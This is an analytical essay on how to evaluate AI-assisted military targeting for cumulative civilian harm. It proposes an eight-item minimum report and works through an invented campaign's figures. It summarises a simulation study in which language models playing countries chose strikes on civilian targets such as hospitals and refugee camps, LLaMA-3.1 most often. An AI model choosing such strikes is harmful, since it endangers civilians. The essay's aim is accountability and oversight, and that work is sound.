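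The ICTY committee used NATO's totals cautiously. NATO had flown 10,484 strike sorties and released 23,614 munitions, and about 500 civilians had died. The committee said these figures did not indicate a campaign aimed at causing substantial civilian casualties, but it still examined individual incidents, including 10 of the 12 deadliest that Human Rights Watch had documented.

Existing law covers some cumulative harm. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) says that attackers must anticipate foreseeable indirect and cumulative effects on civilian infrastructure. If an air force has destroyed two of a town's three water pumping stations, bombing the third could leave everyone without water, so planners must consider the whole town, not just the people who live near the station. This requirement does less to limit strikes on homes, because the thousandth strike may be expected to kill about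 as many people as the first.

Cumulative civilian harm may also be relevant to other crimes. An article for Just Security discusses its implications for crimes against humanity and genocide, and for whether a case is grave enough for the International Criminal Court, though it describes the concept as still in development. Governments can also limit total harm through policy, without a change in the law.

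Some scholars have proposed a new rule requiring governments to regularly weigh a war's overall harm against its strategic aims. This would directly address the critics' concern, but it would be hard to enforce against a government that believed its country's survival was at stake, because it could claim that survival justified almost any number of deaths.

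## What an evaluation of AI targeting should report

The files that could establish whether an individual attack was lawful could also show, when combined across attacks, whether an AI system is making a campaign more dangerous for civilians. Militaries seldom publish these files, so researchers usually have to use simulations to test the models they can access.

### A simulated air war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how three language models choose targets. Drinkall picked GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 because their developers had Pentagon contracts. The study concerns software that drafts plans for commanders, unlike Lavender, which scores individual people.

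In each simulation, one model plays six unnamed countries in an air conflict. The setting is the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and everything else stays the same. Each country chooses up to three actions a turn for 14 turns, from a list of 30 that includes diplomatic messages and cyber operations. Half of the actions are strikes, with five on military targets such as airbases, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and ports, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall assigned each dual-use or civilian strike a fixed number of civilian casualties by averaging three real attacks, which gave 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital.

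Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model and summarised the choices with four metrics:

- **Civilian target rate:** the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation. It was 3.47 for LLaMA-3.1, 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini-2.5.
- **Dual-use target rate:** the same average for dual-use targets. It ranged from 14.77 to 17.43, and the differences between models could be due to chance.
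- **Mean simulated casualties:** the average casualty number across all dual-use and civilian strikes. It was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5.
- **Maximum simulated casualties:** the casualty number of the worst strike in each simulation, averaged over all simulations. LLaMA-3.1 scored clearly higher than GPT-4o.

LLaMA-3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in 20 of its 30 simulations, and Gemini-2.5 did so in five. Mean simulated casualties across the three models rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test with a single question per model would not have detected that rise.

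These results can help someone choose between models, but they don't measure harm in the field. A simulated hospital strike causes 210 casualties whatever the time of day and whether or not anyone warned the patients. The simulation counts no civilian casualties from strikes on military targets, so a model could bomb a weapons factory in the middle of a city without affecting its score. It also has no staff officer to reject a bad suggestion. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human players for comparison. Newer models have since replaced the three models tested.

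The metrics can also mislead. The civilian target "rate" is a count of strikes, and LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 is about 1.4 per cent of the 252 actions that six countries can take in 14 turns. The mean number of simulated casualties per strike falls if a model adds strikes that are less harmful. A model that bombs one hospital has a mean of 210. If it also bombs 20 bridges, its mean drops to about 15, although total simulated casualties rise from 210 to 310.

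### What official testing rules cover

A Pentagon directive from 2023 requires a review of autonomous weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment" in their use, but doesn't clearly define those levels. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a fuller framework, which the Senate Armed Services Committee included in its draft of the annual defence bill in June 2026. Military AI systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that the systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A new repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

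Data on near misses would be especially valuable because they include strikes that somebody stopped in time. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds at a time when the office could take on a large new duty.

According to Hudson, the House version would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to software that supports planning and target development. Hudson also reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends reviews after operations, and retesting or suspending an AI system if doubts arise about its reliability, safety or legality. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the efforts in Congress but think important gaps remain.

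Most of these rules concern whether a system works as intended. A targeting system can work as intended and still lead to many more civilian deaths, for instance by correctly finding thousands of junior fighters at home with their families. An evaluator needs figures from the campaign itself to detect that.

### A minimum report

Eight items would let a reader check most of the claims that militaries and their critics make.

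| Item | What it reveals | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes and target mix, before and after adoption | Whether the force attacks more often, or in places where more civilians live | The military, in its strike logs |
| False discovery rate, with the sampling method and results for subgroups | How often the system flags the wrong people or places, and which kinds it gets wrong most | The unit that runs the software, plus an independent team to check a sample |
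| Expected and recorded civilian deaths | Whether commanders approve strikes on realistic forecasts | Military planners for the forecasts; recorders, hospitals and investigators for the deaths |
| Composition of harm | Who is dying, where and in what circumstances | Families, hospitals and casualty recorders |
| Worst strikes | Whether a few disasters account for much of the harm | Monitors, and the military's file on each strike |
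| Review time and rejection rate | Whether people have time to check suggestions and ever refuse them | The military and its contractor, in the software's logs |
| Strikes never assessed | How much of the campaign the casualty figures leave out | The military's civilian harm staff |
| Uncertainty | Which differences could be due to chance or missing records | Whoever does the calculations |

No single organisation holds all the information this evaluation needs. The military knows what it aimed at and how many deaths it expected, while relatives and neighbours know who was in the house. Somebody has to match the two sets of records strike by strike, using times and coordinates.

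An evaluation needs to report the review time along with the rejection rate, to test the worry about speed that Oliverio attributes to critics. The software's logs don't record how carefully reviewers read a file, so a long review time is weaker evidence of careful review than a very short one is of inadequate review.

The Pentagon's report on civilian casualties in 2025 shows why strikes that nobody has assessed need their own line. Airwars says the report leaves out the American attacks on boats, whereas officials quoted in The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) said it found that those attacks had killed no civilians. A report should make clear whether a strike was assessed and found to have killed no civilians, or was never assessed. The Pentagon's report also gives no detailed breakdown of the dead by age or sex.

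### A specimen for an invented campaign

An air force adopts an AI targeting tool on 1 July. Its report compares the six months before that date with the six months after. "Sites" are military sites such as depots and barracks.

| | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 500 | 800 |
| Target mix | 400 sites, 100 homes | 480 sites, 320 homes |
| Strikes on targets the tool nominated | 0 | 610 |
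| Nominations | 700 | 2,000 |
| Wrong nominations in a random sample, taken before human review | 22 of 200 (11%; interval 7 to 16%) | 48 of 400 (12%; interval 9 to 16%) |
| The same, for sites | 14 of 150 (9%) | 10 of 250 (4%) |
| The same, for homes | 8 of 50 (16%) | 38 of 150 (25%) |
| Median review time | 3 hours | 14 minutes |
| Nominations rejected | 126 (18%) | 60 (3%) |
| Strikes assessed for civilian harm | 360 sites, 90 homes | 400 sites, 200 homes |
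| Strikes never assessed | 40 sites, 10 homes | 80 sites, 120 homes |
| Civilian deaths forecast, assessed strikes | 126 (72 at sites, 54 in homes) | 120 (60 at sites, 60 in homes) |
| Civilian deaths recorded, same strikes | 252 (72 at sites, 180 in homes) | 420 (60 at sites, 360 in homes) |
| Recorded deaths divided by forecast | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Children among the civilian dead | 71 (28%) | 168 (40%) |
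| Civilian share of all deaths | 53 to 60% | 58 to 68% |
| Deadliest strike | 19 dead, 4 forecast | 64 dead, 5 forecast |
| Deaths in the ten deadliest strikes | 88 (35%) | 210 (50%) |
| Estimated civilian deaths, all strikes | About 280 | About 650 |

Overall, 12 per cent of the tool's nominations were wrong, compared with 11 per cent of the analysts', so the air force could truthfully announce that the tool is about as accurate as its analysts. The announcement would not reveal that the tool was better than the analysts at identifying depots and may have been worse at identifying homes. The earlier sample included only 50 homes, too few to be sure that the tool was worse at identifying them.

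Human review also weakened. If 12 per cent of 2,000 nominations were wrong, there were 240 mistakes. Reviewers rejected only 60 nominations, so at least 180 mistakes got through. At the low end of the interval, the minimum is still about 120. Before the tool arrived, analysts made about 77 mistakes and reviewers rejected 126 nominations, so reviewers could have caught every mistake.

The estimate of 650 deaths includes unassessed strikes, assuming they were as deadly as assessed strikes on the same kind of target. Ignoring the target type would give only 560, because most of the unassessed strikes were on homes. The estimate could be too high if staff skipped strikes that seemed harmless, or too low if they skipped strikes in districts too dangerous to visit.

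None of this proves that the tool caused the increase, since the air force may have loosened its rules in the same month.

### Comparing forecasts with results

After the air force adopted the tool, its planners forecast 120 civilian deaths in the assessed strikes, and investigators recorded 420. The calibration ratio, which is recorded deaths divided by forecast deaths, was therefore 3.5. A ratio of one would mean that the total forecast matched the total recorded.

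The forecast and the death count have to cover the same strikes. Planners forecast another 48 deaths for the 200 strikes that nobody assessed, or 168 in all. An air force that divided the 420 deaths found in the assessed strikes by 168 would look better, with a ratio of 2.5 instead of 3.5, only because it had compared forecasts for every strike with deaths from some of them.

An evaluation should also report the ratio of recorded to forecast deaths for each type of target. At military sites, planners forecast 60 deaths and investigators recorded 60, a ratio of one. In homes, planners forecast 60 and investigators recorded 360, a ratio of six. If commanders multiplied every forecast by the overall ratio of 3.5, they would overestimate deaths at military sites and still badly underestimate deaths in homes.

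An evaluator should then check whether a single strike explains the gap. Without the deadliest strike, 356 people died against a forecast of 115, still a ratio of 3.1. To estimate the effect of chance more fully, an analyst can draw 600 strikes at random from the list of assessed strikes, allowing repeats, recalculate the ratio, and repeat this thousands of times. The analyst should sample whole strikes rather than individual deaths, because deaths in the same building aren't independent.

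Gaps in the evidence mostly make the measured ratio lower than the true one. Investigators may not have found every body, and the strikes killed 70 people whose status nobody could establish. If all 70 were civilians, the ratio would be 4.1.

Anyone who claims that software has reduced expected harm should also have to show what happened to recorded harm. In this campaign, the number of civilian deaths planners expected per strike on a home fell by half, from 0.6 before July to 0.3 afterwards, but the recorded average fell only from 2.0 to 1.8. The forecasts alone would suggest that the tool had made these strikes much safer.

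The ratio of forecast to actual civilian deaths can be good even when many civilians die. Planners who correctly forecast 20 deaths for every strike have a perfect ratio. Since their forecasts are accurate, the question becomes why commanders keep approving the strikes.

### Objections

#### Secrecy

Armed forces can reasonably say that an enemy would exploit some of this information. If a report revealed that the software loses track of men who swap phones, fighters would do so to avoid being tracked. That is a good reason to withhold the causes of errors, but not the number of strikes or the ages of the dead, most of which the enemy already knows.

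A military could publish totals after six months, when they no longer reveal much about current operations. For the most sensitive items, auditors with security clearance could check a sample of files and say publicly whether the published figures match them. RAND's researchers had access to strike logs from Raqqa, Larry Lewis studied classified records from Afghanistan, and both published summaries.

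The Pentagon may soon have a way to collect some of this information. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a note from the law firm Wiley, describes a proposed programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with procedures to protect classified and proprietary information. The programme would favour non-punitive reporting, which should make people more willing to admit mistakes. But its purpose is to inform the Pentagon's leaders, so Congress would have to require publication for the public to learn about the incidents.

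#### Gaming

People who know their superiors will judge them by a number often find ways to improve it. Planners judged by the calibration ratio could inflate every forecast. Reviewers judged by their rejection rate could ask for 300 worthless nominations and reject them all, which in the invented campaign would raise the rate from 3 to 16 per cent without stopping one mistaken strike. The easiest way to reduce recorded deaths is to investigate fewer strikes.

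Publishing the items together makes the figures harder to manipulate. If a force stops investigating, its count of unassessed strikes will rise. If it splits each attack into several "strikes" to lower its civilian harm rate, its strike count will jump without a matching rise in munitions. Auditors could also test reviewers by adding 50 known mistakes to a copy of the nomination queue that isn't connected to live operations. If reviewers catch 45 of them, that is much better evidence that they can spot mistakes than any rejection rate.

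#### Cost

If one assessment takes an analyst five days, investigating all 13,500 strikes reported in Iran would take about 300 people a full year. An evaluator could instead investigate a sample made up of the 300 strikes with the most serious allegations and a random 500 of the rest, which would take about 18 people a year.

AI may reduce the work further. Turse reports that a prototype assistant cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an American army exercise. That figure measures only speed, so somebody still needs to check whether the faster assessments are as good, for example by having experienced staff redo a sample without the assistant.

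The military may also benefit from this spending. In *Civilian harm mitigation in large-scale combat operations*, Karlshoej-Pedersen, Lewis and Dorsey (2025) conclude that American efforts to reduce civilian casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq worked, with no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in losses among friendly troops. They accept that a larger and faster war would make it harder to learn from each incident in time. Lewis helped develop the American approach, so he is not neutral, but he knows the data unusually well.

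#### Counting as a way to justify harm

The political scientist Thomas Gregory makes a deeper objection, that the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan counted dead civilians mainly to fight more effectively. He concluded this after interviewing more than 20 people from the coalition, including senior commanders and staff who had worked on its casualty records.

The 2008 tracking cell followed an attack on the village of Azizabad that August. The coalition first announced that no civilians had died, then said five had. After mobile phone footage of the bodies emerged, it investigated again and accepted that 33 had died. UN investigators put the toll at about 90. According to Gregory, commanders wanted a database to answer allegations of civilian deaths quickly and dispute those they thought false. Later they used the data to adjust their use of force so they could keep killing insurgents without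 alienating the population. Gregory argues that the counts became part of the violence and encouraged the belief that enough data can make war humane.

Gregory's evidence about motives is strong and points to a danger. A commander who protects civilians because their deaths help the enemy recruit has less reason to protect them in a war where recruitment doesn't matter. Casualty categories can also serve the military's purposes. One coalition briefing defined civilian casualties as the number of women and children killed or injured, which left out every civilian man.

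But a rule change can save civilians whatever the commander's reasons for making it. The coalition once reported that the number of civilians its troops killed and injured had fallen by more than 20 per cent, even though it had many more troops in the country. Without records, nobody could have checked that claim or noticed when rates rose. The more important lesson is that a military with sole access to the data can use them to rebut allegations and ignore the rest. Independent recorders should therefore have a formal role. Men should be counted as civilians unless there is evidence that they were not, and no government should present a complete report as proof that its strikes were acceptable.

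Counting civilian harm can also achieve nothing. Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues note that the coalition against Islamic State had a cell to track it, but made no operational changes when the rates went up.

### Who could require such a report

#### The United States

The United States came closest to building the necessary institutions. In August 2022 the Pentagon published a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. It created a centre of expertise, new posts in the military commands and a shared database of civilian harm.

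The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), reviewed the plan in May 2026 and found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Then senior officials proposed eliminating or drastically shrinking the programme. The Secretary of Defense had announced no decision by April 2026, but offices acted as though he had. The Army stopped paying for the database, which had been on track for first use that October, and staff left or moved to other jobs. The department did not fully achieve any of the objectives by the deadline.

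The cuts were one of several causes. Many offices had struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024. Still, an unfinished programme can recover more easily from slow hiring than from losing its staff. According to Turse, the centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025.

The laws behind the programme are still in force and require the Pentagon to have a civilian casualty policy, comply with it and run the centre. The Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" and recommended a plan to make sure it does. The Under Secretary responsible for policy disagreed that a plan was needed, and the Joint Staff maintained that the department's offices were still meeting their legal duties. According to an analysis in Just Security, the Pentagon is violating both its own policy and federal law.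 The centre's former chief of harm assessments told The Intercept that the review was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

The effect on assessments is already visible. The Intercept reports that Central Command's civilian harm team has shrunk from ten people to one, and that 15 attacks in Yemen from the spring of 2025 were still under review in August 2026. In May the command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, told senators that 13,629 munitions had been used in Iran and that there was one active civilian casualty investigation. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents there, though Israel may be responsible for some. A minimum report would list nearly all the American strikes as never assessed.

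Congress could require most of the eight items by extending the annual casualty report it already receives. Airwars calls that report a positive example of state practice, because hardly any other military publishes one, but says past editions were late and full of errors. The Senate committee's draft would add the records of target selection that an auditor needs. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate committee had approved its own.

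The United States could also ask its partners for the same figures. The 2022 plan required American commands to assess how well allies prevent and respond to civilian harm, including their past record. A government that wants American weapons or intelligence would have a strong incentive to provide the figures.

#### The Netherlands and Britain

The Dutch case shows that a parliament can get a strike investigated, but that it can take years. In June 2015 a Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up and killed at least 70 civilians. The government at first denied what had happened. Parliament asked for an inquiry, which began in 2020 and published its findings in January 2025, almost ten years after the attack. It found that the military had misinterpreted the area around the target, and criticised failures in intelligence and oversight.

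Since 2021 the Dutch defence ministry has also met regularly with academics and civil society groups to improve its policy, in what it calls the Roadmap Process. Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues consider this a model for other countries, though they say many of the resulting recommendations are only now starting to take effect. Two of them have taken part in the process, so they have a stake in its success.

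They found no public evidence that Britain has a working system for tracking the civilians its forces harm, or a published method for investigating reports that don't allege a crime. They recommend that the defence ministry set up an office to track harm and look for patterns, publish the criteria it uses to judge allegations, and accept evidence from outside groups. They also want regular reports to Parliament, with wider access to classified briefings where appropriate. Britain could adopt the minimum report from the start, since it has no system to replace.

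#### A mandatory pause

Because a report published months later doesn't protect anyone while the fighting continues, Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would automatically suspend the AI system in comparable missions, start an independent review of the data and approvals, and require the military to explain the system's role in public. The idea comes from the "error budget" used by software companies, an agreed level of failure beyond which they stop releasing new features until they fix the problem.

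The main difficulty is that the effect of a pause depends on what the military does during it. Suppose the software lowers civilian deaths from 1.0 to 0.7 per strike. If commanders make the same 100 strikes without it, 100 civilians die instead of 70, but if they postpone half the strikes, 50 die. A stop rule would work best if it also delayed attacks that can wait, such as those on fixed buildings, and exempted urgent ones, such as those on missiles about to launch.

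Congress would also have to define "grave" and "credible". A threshold of one death would stop the software almost permanently in a large war, while a threshold of 100 would not have covered the strike on the detention centre in Yemen. An enemy might invent casualties to trigger a pause, so a single unverified report shouldn't be enough. Checking can be quick. After Minab, the military reportedly had evidence of the strike on the school almost immediately, so a pause could have begun within days, while planners may still have been choosing targets from the same outdated records.
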